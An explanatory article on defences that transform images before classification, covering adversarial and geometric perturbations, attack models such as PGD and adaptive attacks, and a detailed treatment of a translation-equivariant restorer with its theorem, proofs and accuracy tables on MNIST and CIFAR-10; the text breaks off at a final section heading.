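# Restoring or transforming images before classification as a defence against adversarial and geometric perturbations

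## What a pre-classifier defence is and how it is tested

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "dog" or "car". Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can often make it return a wrong label. A pre-classifier defence tries to prevent this without changing the classifier. It transforms each incoming image, for instance by shifting or rotating it back into place, compressing it, smoothing it or redrawing it with a generative model, and passes only the result to the classifier.

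Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. The term "adversarial example" dates from about 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that a very small change to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, reproduce one of the original pictures, a dog that AlexNet labels an ostrich after an attacker adds a perturbation too faint to see.

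### Two kinds of perturbation

An attacker adds a change δ to a clean image x with correct label y. The changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier f mislabels it, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. Most papers also require that f classifies the clean image correctly. Most work keeps the size of δ, measured by a norm, below a budget ε, because without a limit the attacker could trivially succeed by pasting in a picture of something else.

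Three norms are common. The ℓ₀ norm counts how many pixels change, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, written 8/255. Under this budget, a pixel of value 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every pixel may change at once. Norm-bounded perturbations dominate the field because they are easy to define and compare, though real attackers need not stay within these bounds. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but argue that a system that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

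Geometric perturbations move the content of the image, for example by translation, rotation or scaling. Norms are a poor measure of these changes. If a photograph of a black door in a white wall is shifted by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the door go from black to white, so the ℓ∞ norm of the change is as large as it can be, though no viewer would notice. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 therefore does not cover a one-pixel shift, which can be enough to change a classifier's answer.

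Geometric attacks are easier to search than norm-bounded ones because they have fewer parameters. A translation has two and a rotation has one, while a norm-bounded perturbation has one for every pixel value. Whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction produce only 49 images, so a tester can try them all. Carlini and colleagues recommend random rotations and translations as a check on any defence that claims general robustness, partly because a brute-force search doesn't use gradients, so bad gradients can't affect it.

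### The system f(g(x))

A preprocessor g is any function applied to an image x before it reaches the classifier f, so the whole system is f(g(x)). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares defences in this form by keeping the same ordinary ResNet-50 as f and varying g from a mean filter through JPEG compression to several diffusion models.

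Preprocessors include restorers, which estimate the geometric transformation an image has undergone and invert it. Other preprocessors perform canonicalisation, which maps every transformed version of an image to one standard version, or purification, which tries to remove an adversarial perturbation, usually with a generative model. In every case the attacker alters x before g receives it, so Serban and colleagues count any preprocessing of the raw input as part of the system under attack.

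The appeal of a separate preprocessor is mostly practical, since it needs no retraining of f and one module can serve many models. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for instance, reports results for its fine-tuned purifiers in front of two different classifiers, a WideResNet-70-16 and a ResNet-50, and presents this adaptability as a main advantage. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, training on small colour photographs took seven attack steps per image in every pass through the data, and the developer must repeat this process for every new classifier.

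### Projected gradient descent

To find out whether a defence works, a tester has to attack it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It searches the allowed region around a clean image for a point where the system does badly:

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε around x.
2. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the system gives less weight to the correct label, and its gradient with respect to every pixel.
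3. Move each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, keep all values in the valid range, and return to step 2.

In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm,

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the pulling back, or projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε and stops.

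Measured accuracy depends on how many steps the attack takes. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8. The network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same in every test, so the lower figures reflect a better search. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, and an attack may fail because it is weak. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often.

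### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. When a preprocessor g is placed before the classifier f, most results depend on whether the attacker also knows about g. An oblivious attacker does not, so it runs PGD against f alone and submits the resulting image, which then passes through g. An adaptive attacker knows g and runs the search against f(g(x)).

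Papers use inconsistent terms for what an attacker knows. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who does not know the defence, whereas Akhtar and colleagues use it for one with partial knowledge of the target model. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge", and they see no justification for studying this case except as a bare minimum. They base this view on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design. A defender may keep some things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but not the method.

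Many preprocessors, including JPEG, have no useful gradient, and others behave differently on each run. Adaptive attackers usually handle the first problem by running the real preprocessor forward and using a smooth approximation to compute its gradient (BPDA, backward pass differentiable approximation). They handle the second by averaging gradients over many random draws (EOT, expectation over transformation).

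*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distinction between oblivious and adaptive attackers matters. In its experiment, a small image classifier on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise forwards the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to flood the cloud by lowering the small classifier's confidence, so the experiment measures the share of images forwarded, not accuracy. A PGD attack at 8/255 raised that share from 46.3% to 99.9%. The team then placed preprocessors that need no training in front of the classifier, testing twelve settings that included JPEG compression, coarser colour values, added noise, a median filter and random resizing. The best setting against an oblivious attacker, JPEG at quality 50, reduced the share to 85.6%. Against an adaptive attacker, the share was at least 99.8% with all twelve settings.

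Accuracy also drops under adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that accuracy with either JPEG compression or BaRT, a defence built from random transformations, fell below 10% on two of its classifiers under adaptive attacks at 4/255. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the defence to 8.3% against an adaptive one. That paper tested inputs given to AI agents rather than ordinary classification images, so the exact numbers do not carry over.

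In a middle case, the attacker knows the classifier and knows that some purifier stands in front of it, but not which one. Wang and colleagues ran PGD through one purifier, a fast diffusion model, and fed the resulting images unchanged to systems with other purifiers. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across filtering, compression and diffusion. They counted only images that all the systems had labelled correctly beforehand, so the figure excludes ordinary mistakes. This suggests that keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between purifiers at random, gives weak protection.

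*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attack as closer to investigation than to a fixed recipe. The attacker looks for reasons the defence might fail, writes a loss function that exploits them, runs the attack, and revises it. Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence if little effort went into the attack.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

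Clean accuracy and robust accuracy summarise a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images for which f(g(x)) = y. Robust accuracy is the share of images for which f(g(x + δ)) = y, where δ comes from a stated attack within a stated budget. Both measure f and g together. Clean accuracy can differ from the accuracy of f alone because, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out, f may label the processed image differently from the original.

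Clean accuracy or robust accuracy alone can mislead. If a preprocessor replaced every image with the same grey square, no attack could change its output, but the classifier would score only 10% on ten equally common classes, with or without an attack. Real preprocessors also involve a trade-off, though a less extreme one. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, preprocessing lowered the small classifier's 73.1% clean accuracy by up to 6.1 points, and no setting raised it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *AMRM-Pure* reports the highest clean accuracy (80.20%) for a purifier called ADDT, but the highest robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack (36.87%) for its own purifier.

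How much clean accuracy a user should give up depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of images is attacked, overall accuracy is (1 − p) × clean + p × robust, where clean and robust are the accuracies on unattacked and attacked images. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% on attacked ones, while the same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean images. If an attack reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero and all mistakes are equally harmful, the defended network has higher overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of images are attacked. If mistakes on attacked images do far more harm than ordinary mistakes, the defence is worthwhile at a lower attack rate.

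A robust accuracy figure also means little unless the attack is specified. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports 65.6% robust and 69.0% clean accuracy for a purifier called EditorClean, on a sample where the attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. The paper states that the attack did not differentiate through the purifier, so the 65.6% applies to an oblivious attacker and is little evidence of accuracy against an adaptive one.

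### Three questions about separation

People who speak of a "modular" defence tend to run together three claims that can come apart:

- Can a developer train the preprocessor without the classifier?
- Can a user swap in another classifier afterwards?
- Can a tester infer the security of the whole from tests of the parts?

JPEG compression meets the training condition because it needs no training, but a network that learns to clean images from one classifier's mistakes does not. Swapping classifiers is easy in that g outputs an image, which any classifier with the right input size will accept. Accuracy may still drop, because the new classifier may not have been trained on images with the artefacts that g leaves. Neither property indicates whether a defence is secure, as a small calculation shows.

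Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let g round each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.5. If an attacker changes a pixel from 0.20 to 0.24, g removes the change, since both values round to 0. If the attacker makes a change of the same size from 0.24 to 0.28, the rounded value goes from 0 to 0.5, so g makes the change more than twelve times as large.

A perturbation changes a rounded pixel only if it pushes the pixel's value across a rounding boundary, at 0.25 or 0.75. If pixel values are spread evenly, a budget of 0.04 puts 16% of them within reach of a boundary. Most of an oblivious attacker's changes fall on the other 84% and are rounded away, but an adaptive attacker can concentrate on the pixels that will cross. Rounding also doesn't reduce the average change. A shift of 0.04 in a random direction carries 8% of pixels over a boundary and changes each by 0.5, so the average is still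 0.04, made up of larger changes to fewer pixels.

Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, note that faint noise can change a pixel's most significant bits; going from 127 to 128, for example, flips all eight bits. During training, they add random noise before rounding to soften the boundaries. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the values after a classifier's first layer to three bits. This brought the clean and attacked values closer together for attack budgets up to about 3 out of 255, but moved them further apart for larger budgets. Rounding throughout the network to five bits left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.7% against 94.8%, but cut accuracy under a one-step attack from 39.3% to 30.2%, so testing only on clean images would have missed the damage.

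The sensitivity of f(g(x)) to small perturbations can sometimes be bounded by studying f and g separately. A function has Lipschitz constant k if it never enlarges the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of k. When functions are applied in sequence, their constants multiply, so the constant of f(g(x)) is at most that of f times that of g. If both are small, a small perturbation stays small. Lin and colleagues use this property to control error from layer to layer. But rounding has no finite constant. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 sends 0.2499 to 0 and 0.2501 to 0.5, which enlarges the distance between them 2,500 times, and closer pairs on either side of 0.25 are enlarged even more. If g rounds its input, this method gives no finite bound, even if f has a small constant, so the tester has to attack f(g(x)) as a whole or prove something about it directly.

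## Translation equivariance and the theorem behind restorers

To move an image back into place, a restorer has to estimate how far the image has moved. One way is to use a network whose output moves by the same amount as its input, so that the position of a landmark in the output, such as the largest value, gives the shift. In *Restore Translation Using Equivariant Neural Networks*, Wang, Yu and Gao (2023) built a restorer on this idea, starting from a theorem about which layers such a network can contain.

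### Shifts on a grid that wraps around

Take a row of n pixels numbered from 0 to n − 1, and treat the numbering as a circle, so that pixel n is pixel 0 again. A translation by M steps, written T^M, moves every value M places along:

T^M(x)[i] = x[i − M], counting i − M modulo n.

With four pixels, a one-step shift turns (5, 5, 9, 5) into (5, 5, 5, 9), and a second step gives (9, 5, 5, 5). In an image, i and M each have a vertical and a horizontal component, but the definition is otherwise the same. These translations are cyclic, so T^(−M) undoes T^M exactly. A realistic translation can't be undone exactly, because some of the content has left the frame.

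A map w from images to images of the same size is translation-equivariant if, for every image x and every shift M,

w(T^M(x)) = T^M(w(x)).

A network w is translation-invariant if translating its input doesn't change its output, so that w(T^M(x)) = w(x). A classifier should be invariant, since a dog is still a dog on the left of the picture. But the network that estimates the shift must not be, because its output would then be the same for every shift.

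### The theorem and its proof

The basic layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias c, giving Wx + c. W has one row for each output pixel. Wang, Yu and Gao's theorem is that this layer is translation-equivariant if and only if

- row i of W is the first row shifted by i steps, for every i, and
- all entries of c are equal.

They call such a matrix a circular filter. For four pixels in a row it looks like this:

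```
      | w0  w1  w2  w3 |
W  =  | w3  w0  w1  w2 |
      | w2  w3  w0  w1 |
      | w1  w2  w3  w0 |
```

For example, if the first row is (1, −1, 0, 0), the layer subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from that pixel. It turns (5, 5, 9, 5) into (0, −4, 4, 0). It turns the shifted input (5, 5, 5, 9) into (0, 0, −4, 4), which is the first output shifted by one step.

In two dimensions, the rows of W shift on the image grid rather than along the list of pixels. For example, a 2-by-2 image can have its pixels listed as top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. If the first row of W is (p, q, r, s), the second is (q, p, s, r), because a horizontal shift swaps the two pixels in each line of the image. For a 32-by-32 greyscale image, equivariance reduces the layer's parameters from 1,049,600 to 1,025.

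The proof compares the two sides of the definition at a single output pixel. Write w_i for row i of W, so that the output at pixel i is w_i · x + c[i]. If the shift comes after the layer, pixel i receives the value that was at pixel i − M:

w_(i−M) · x + c[i − M].

If the shift comes before the layer, pixel i has the value w_i · T^M(x) + c[i]. A dot product doesn't change when both vectors shift together, so shifting the image forward has the same effect as shifting the row back:

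T^(−M)(w_i) · x + c[i].

The layer is equivariant exactly when these two expressions agree for every x, i and M.

Suppose first that W and c satisfy the conditions, so that w_i = T^i(w_0) and c is constant. Then T^(−M)(w_i) = T^(i−M)(w_0) = w_(i−M), the bias terms are equal, and the two expressions agree.

Conversely, suppose the expressions agree for every image x. For an all-zero image, both dot products are zero, so c[i − M] = c[i] for every i and M, and c is constant. The bias terms then cancel, leaving w_(i−M) · x = T^(−M)(w_i) · x for every x. When x has a single nonzero pixel, this equality means the two rows agree at that pixel. This holds for every pixel, so the rows are identical. Setting i = 0 gives w_(−M) = T^(−M)(w_0) for every M, which is the condition on the rows.

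### How much of the theorem is new

Multiplying an input x by a circular filter W is the same as circular convolution. If a is the first column of W, output pixel i is the sum over j of a[i − j] x[j]. Wang, Yu and Gao say it is well known that convolutions are equivariant. They present the converse, that an equivariant layer must be a convolution, as their theoretical contribution.

The converse is much older than 2023. A standard result in signal processing is that a linear system that behaves the same way at every moment is a convolution with its response to a single pulse. Bamieh's tutorial *Discovering Transforms* (2018) gives the finite version, that a matrix has the circular structure if and only if it commutes with the one-step circular shift, and leaves the converse as an exercise. The extension to grids with several dimensions is not new either, since *A semidiscrete version of the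 Citti-Petitot-Sarti model* (2017) defines these matrices for any finite commutative group of shifts.

*On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (Kondor and Trivedi, 2018) proved that the layers of a neural network are all equivariant to a compact group of transformations if and only if they are all generalised convolutions. The cyclic shifts of a finite grid form such a group. The paper left out the bias for simplicity, but shifting an all-zero image leaves it unchanged, so the bias of an equivariant layer must be the same at every position.

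The 2023 paper contributes a short, elementary proof that includes the bias and works in any number of dimensions. Its more original step is to put a network of circular filters in front of an unmodified classifier to estimate the shift. The paper proves that a suitable estimator exists for any finite dataset in which no image is a shifted copy of itself or of another.

### Why ordinary networks lose the property

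A network also needs nonlinear steps between its layers, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU applies the same rule σ to each pixel separately, so it makes no difference whether a value moves before or after the rule acts on it:

σ(T^M(x))[i] = σ(x[i − M]) = T^M(σ(x))[i].

*WallpaperNet* (2026) makes this argument for any symmetry that only rearranges coordinates. *Enhancing Image Restoration Transformer via Adaptive Translation Equivariance* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that chains and sums of equivariant steps are also equivariant. A stack of layers σ(Wx + c) with circular filters and constant biases is therefore exactly equivariant at any depth. With several channels, each pair of input and output channels has its own circular filter, and each output channel has its own constant bias.

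Ordinary convolutional networks also apply one filter across the whole image, but some of their layers shrink it. A layer with stride 2 keeps only every second value. From (1, 0, 0, 0) it keeps (1, 0), and from the one-step shift (0, 1, 0, 0) it keeps (0, 0). No shift of (1, 0) gives (0, 0), so a one-pixel shift erases the signal. A two-step shift preserves it, since (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which is (1, 0) shifted by one step.

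Pooling layers, which summarise small neighbourhoods, usually have a stride as well. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) uses the example signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but after the signal is shifted by one step it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). Averaging the pairs is not translation-equivariant either, since it gives (0, 1, 0, 1) before the shift and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) after it.

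Translation equivariance weakens with each subsampling step. Zhang measured this in a VGG network, a standard convolutional classifier, on the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, using wrap-around edges to remove border effects. Every layer before the first subsampling was perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance held only for shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, and each further subsampling doubled that number. The network subsamples five times, so by the end exact equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, which leave these images unchanged because they wrap around.

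Zero padding breaks equivariance even without a stride. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that the filter can be applied at the edges. Suppose a filter adds each pixel's left neighbour to it in a four-pixel row. With wrap-around, the first two rows of its matrix are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and the second is a shifted copy of the first. With zero padding, the first row becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) but the second doesn't change, so the theorem's condition fails. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that such edge effects let a network encode absolute position. They also cite Azulay and Weiss's finding that a one-pixel shift can change a trained classifier's output with 30% probability.

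### Repairs inside the classifier

One remedy is to remove every stride, but Chaman and Dokmanić consider the extra memory and computation impractical for large networks. An estimator made of circular filters also needs this extra memory and computation, because it must keep the full image size in every layer.

Zhang's remedy comes from signal processing. Sampling a signal too coarsely turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing. The usual solution is to blur the signal before sampling it. Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and adds a small blur between them. In his eight-number example, the maximum at every position is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Blurring with weights ¼, ½, ¼ and keeping every second value gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), or (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) after a one-step shift. The blur reduces the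 largest difference between the two outputs from 1 to 0.25. For a strided convolution, Zhang computes the filter and ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples.

Blurring is only a partial repair. The two blurred outputs both sum to 3, so a network that averaged each one immediately would give the same answer for both. But if the next layer subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU, the first output becomes (0, 0.25, 0, 0.25) and the second becomes all zeros, so the sums no longer match. Chaman and Dokmanić show that even an ideal blur doesn't prevent this. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that its pooling step is shift-equivariant, but by the same argument, a later ReLU may break this property.

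Chaman and Dokmanić instead change which values the network keeps. Subsampling a row with stride 2 can keep either the even positions or the odd ones, and the two results are called polyphase components. For (1, 0, 0, 0), the even component is (1, 0) and the odd one is (0, 0). For the shifted signal (0, 1, 0, 0), the two are swapped. An ordinary network always keeps the even component. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the component with the larger norm, which is (1, 0) for both signals. An image has s² components at stride s, so it has four at stride 2.

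The selected outputs are identical up to a shift, so a later ReLU can't make them differ in any other way. If the network ends by averaging each channel over all positions, its output is exactly invariant to shifts, even before training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only affine layers with outputs as large as their inputs.

The guarantee requires wrap-around padding and cyclic translations, so it is no longer exact when new content enters at the edge. It also covers only shifts. The method chooses a component by comparing norms, so if two components have almost equal norms, a tiny change to a few pixels can switch the choice. Chaman and Dokmanić argue that exact ties have probability zero for images from a continuous distribution, but an attacker who knows the method can look for near-ties.

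Unlike a restorer, both repairs alter the classifier's own layers, and Zhang as well as Chaman and Dokmanić trained their modified networks from scratch.

### Turning rotation into translation

The same theory can be applied to rotation in polar coordinates, which describe each point of an image by its distance r from the centre and its angle φ. Rotating the image by θ adds θ to every φ and leaves r unchanged. If a preprocessor samples the image at n equally spaced angles and stores the samples in a table with one column per angle, a rotation by k × 360°/n shifts the columns by k places. Columns shifted past the end wrap around to the start, since 360° is the same direction as 0°. Circular filters along the angle axis are therefore equivariant to these rotations, with each radius treated as a separate channel. *Foundations of Polar Linear Algebra* (2026) uses circular matrices on an angular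 coordinate in the same way.

Wang, Yu and Gao applied this to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They enlarged each digit to 224 by 224 pixels and sampled it at 36 angles, 10° apart, and 36 radii. The radii start at 112 pixels, the edge of the image, and each is 0.92 times the one before, down to about 6 pixels. Neighbouring samples are about 20 pixels apart on the outermost circle and about 1 pixel apart on the innermost.

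The conversion is inexact for several reasons:

- Most polar sampling points fall between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Rotating the pixel image usually needs interpolation as well, so the table for a rotated image is only approximately a shifted copy of the original table.
- A rotation by 45° falls halfway between two columns, and the nearest whole-column correction leaves an error of 5°. The rotations that Wang, Yu and Gao illustrate are 40°, 90° and 150°, all multiples of 10°, so they don't test this case.
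- The samples miss the corners of the image and a small disc at its centre.
- The method assumes that the image turned about its centre. If the content has also moved sideways, the change is no longer a simple shift of columns.

More angles would reduce the rounding error, but covering all angles exactly creates a problem. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a network has finitely many features and applies functions like ReLU to each one separately, exact equivariance to all rotations forces it to be invariant, so it could not estimate an angle. The polar table avoids this by using only 36 rotations, each of which just rearranges its columns.

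### How approximate equivariance behaves

Recent work on image restoration has measured and bounded the error that remains when equivariance is inexact. In that work, restoration means removing noise, blur or rain, or increasing resolution, rather than undoing a shift.

Hu and colleagues trace the loss of translation equivariance in transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image, to position encodings and to attention within fixed windows. They replace the fixed windows with ones that slide along with each pixel. When enlarging photographs of buildings fourfold, a network with sliding windows scored 28.31 decibels on a measure of closeness to the true image, compared with 27.94 for a fixed-window network of similar size.

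Their full design also includes a branch that shrinks the image, and they compared three ways to do this. Max-pooling scored 87.3% on consistency under shifts, average pooling 91.2% and learned polyphase sampling 91.7%. Image quality was almost the same for all three, at 28.61, 28.67 and 28.64 decibels, and they chose average pooling. Polyphase sampling can be exact in theory, so the remaining inconsistency probably comes from elsewhere in the network. One possible source is the image border, where the sliding windows must stop and become fixed.

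Tan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, derive a bound for transformations such as rotations and reflections. Their analysis starts from an ideal restoration method that minimises a mismatch with the degraded image plus a penalty for unnatural-looking results. Let ε be the most that the average penalty over a dataset can change when the images are transformed, and let h be the spacing between pixels. The method's average squared equivariance error is then at most

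C h² + Ĉ ε,

where C and Ĉ don't depend on h or ε. Halving the pixel spacing cuts the first term to a quarter but leaves the second unchanged, so higher resolution can't compensate for data that lack the symmetry. On a dataset of photographs, Tan and colleagues found that the penalty varied less under rotation when averaged over the whole dataset than for a single image.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The underlying images must be smooth, and the quantity the method minimises must rise at least quadratically away from its minimum. To apply the result to a trained network, Tan and colleagues assume the network closely matches the ideal method. They don't compute the bound's constants for real networks, and they describe their comparison of equivariant and ordinary networks as heuristic guidance.

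A shift estimator can tolerate some error from inexact equivariance. If the error changes each output value by at most e, the largest value stays in the right place as long as it exceeds every other value by more than 2e. This requires a bound on the error at every position in every image. Tan and colleagues bound only an average over pixels and images, and an attacker can choose an image on which the error is far above average.

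## The translation restorer on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The restorer can work out an image's shift from a network's output only if the output has a feature whose position is known for unshifted images. Wang, Yu and Gao therefore train their network to put its largest output at the same position for every unshifted image.

### Estimating the shift and undoing it

The estimator F takes an image and returns one number for each pixel position. It consists entirely of translation-equivariant layers, so shifting the image by M shifts the output by M. Training pushes the largest number to position 0 for unshifted images. The restorer then handles an incoming image in three steps:

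1. Run the image through F.
2. Find the position M of the largest output.
3. Shift the image by −M and pass it to the classifier.

A one-layer estimator for four-pixel images illustrates this. The first row of its circular filter is (1, 0, 0.9, 0), which serves as a template, and the image is the same four numbers. Output i is the match between the image and the template shifted by i places. The unshifted match is 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, and the match at shift 2 is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.80, so F returns (1.81, 0, 1.80, 0). The largest value is at position 0, so the restorer does not move the image. If the image is shifted by one place, to (0, 1, 0, 0.9), F returns (0, 1.81, 0, 1.80), and the restorer moves the image back by one place.

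In two dimensions, positions are numbered row by row. On an image 32 pixels wide, position 67 is row 2, column 3, so the content has moved down two pixels and right three. Row 31 means one pixel up, because the grid wraps around.

Wang, Yu and Gao built the estimator from six ReLU layers, each with one channel, filters of size 9 and no biases. If each filter covers 9 by 9 pixels, the estimator has 486 weights for greyscale digits and 648 for colour photographs, far fewer than the millions in a typical classifier. They say only that training maximises the first output. Raising all the outputs together would achieve nothing, so the loss presumably compares the first output with the rest.

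The restorer is trained without class labels or the classifier. The Spatial Transformer, an older module that also estimates and undoes a transformation, is instead trained together with the classifier.

### What the existence theorem guarantees

Some datasets make the task impossible. Suppose a dataset contains both (5, 9, 5, 5) and the same image shifted by one place, (5, 5, 9, 5). An equivariant F that puts the first image's maximum at position 0 must put the second's at position 1. An image such as (5, 9, 5, 9) equals its own two-step shift, so every value in F's output appears twice and there is no unique maximum. Wang, Yu and Gao call a finite dataset aperiodic if it contains no all-zero image and no image that is a shifted copy of itself or of another. For colour images, the condition also rules out copies made by moving values between channels.

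Their theorem covers any aperiodic dataset of S images with N pixels each, whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 2^(Q+1) − 1. It states that a translation estimator made of circular filters and ReLU exists for this dataset, with

- depth at most 2Q + 4, and
- width at most max(SN, (Q + 1)N).

Ordinary 8-bit images have Q = 7, so 18 layers are enough. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels, the width bound is about 61 million.

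The theorem states only that no output exceeds the first, which would also be true of a network that returned zero everywhere. The proof shows the stronger and more useful result that the first output is strictly the largest.

The proof builds the network by hand. Its first 2Q + 2 layers write every pixel value in binary, starting from the highest digit. For the digit worth 2^q, they compute

x_q = σ(1 − σ(2^q + h − x)),

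where σ is ReLU, x is the pixel value and h is the total worth of the higher digits already found. Take x = 5 with three digits. The first digit is σ(1 − σ(4 − 5)) = 1, the second is σ(1 − σ(2 + 4 − 5)) = 0, and the third is σ(1 − σ(1 + 4 − 5)) = 1, which gives 101. Every pixel goes through the same calculation, so these layers are equivariant.

The last two layers compare the result with stored templates. Each image in the dataset has its own channel, whose filter is the image in binary form divided by its norm. The channel measures how well the input matches its image at every shift. An image matches itself best when unshifted, since that match counts all of its ones, and any other shift misses at least one because the image is aperiodic.

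Responses from the other templates could still outweigh the right one. Wang, Yu and Gao therefore sort the templates by their number of ones and choose biases that suppress every template later in the order than the input. The earlier templates still respond, so the construction multiplies template s by α^(s−1), with α large enough for the right template to outweigh all the earlier ones together. They choose α ≥ 1 + B + 2B², where B is the number of binary digits in an image. For a 32-by-32 greyscale image, B = 8,192, so α is at least about 134 million. With 60,000 templates, the last multiplier has more than 487,000 digits.

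Nobody could run such a network, and the six-layer estimator in the experiments has little in common with it. The proof also relies on a network that stores the dataset's images as templates. This guarantees the right shift for those images and their cyclic translations, but a new image has no template. The network responds to whichever stored images overlap the new one, and the best overlap may occur at any shift. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect good accuracy on test images.

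Equivariance extends to unseen images. Suppose F puts the maximum for an unseen image x at position m instead of 0. For the shifted image T^M(x), the maximum is at m + M, so the restorer returns T^(−m)(x) in both cases. It therefore maps every shifted version of x to the same image, though not necessarily to x itself. This is called canonicalisation, and it holds for any F made of equivariant layers as long as no two positions tie for the maximum.

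### Accuracy on shifted images

Wang, Yu and Gao enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and added a four-pixel black border around the CIFAR-10 photographs. They shifted each image cyclically by a random amount, up to a stated maximum vertically and horizontally. The classifiers were LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

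| Largest shift (pixels) | MNIST, no restorer | MNIST, restorer | CIFAR-10, no restorer | CIFAR-10, restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.89 | 98.59 | 88.21 | 88.18 |
| 1 | 98.21 | 98.59 | 86.58 | 88.18 |
| 2 | 95.41 | 98.59 | 85.90 | 88.18 |
| 4 | 76.61 | 98.59 | 82.16 | 88.18 |
| 8 | 35.70 | 98.59 | 76.01 | 88.18 |

At the largest shifts, the restorer raises accuracy by 62.89 points on MNIST and 12.17 on CIFAR-10. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 and 0.03 points, respectively, so its benefit outweighs the loss even if images move by at most one pixel.

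The team then put the restorer in front of three more CIFAR-10 classifiers, without retraining them, and tested all four classifiers on images shifted by up to four pixels.

| Classifier | Clean, no restorer | Clean, restorer | Shifted, no restorer | Shifted, restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.27 | 89.23 | 83.40 | 89.23 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.21 | 88.18 | 82.16 | 88.18 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.14 | 92.12 | 90.46 | 92.12 |
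| MobileNet v2 | 88.10 | 88.09 | 83.36 | 88.09 |

None of the four loses more than 0.04 points on clean images. The developer can train this preprocessor without the classifier, and the user can swap the classifier later, at least among networks trained on the same dataset with images in the same standard position.

An alternative to the restorer is augmentation, which adds shifted copies of the images to the classifier's training data. Wang, Yu and Gao trained LeNet-5 and VGG-16 with shifts of up to 10% of the image size, which is three pixels on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Both classifiers became much steadier within that range, but their accuracy fell for larger shifts. Adding the restorer prevented this drop. For small shifts, augmentation gives much of the same benefit without an extra step when the classifier is in use, but it requires retraining the classifier, which the restorer avoids.

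### Why accuracy is the same at every shift

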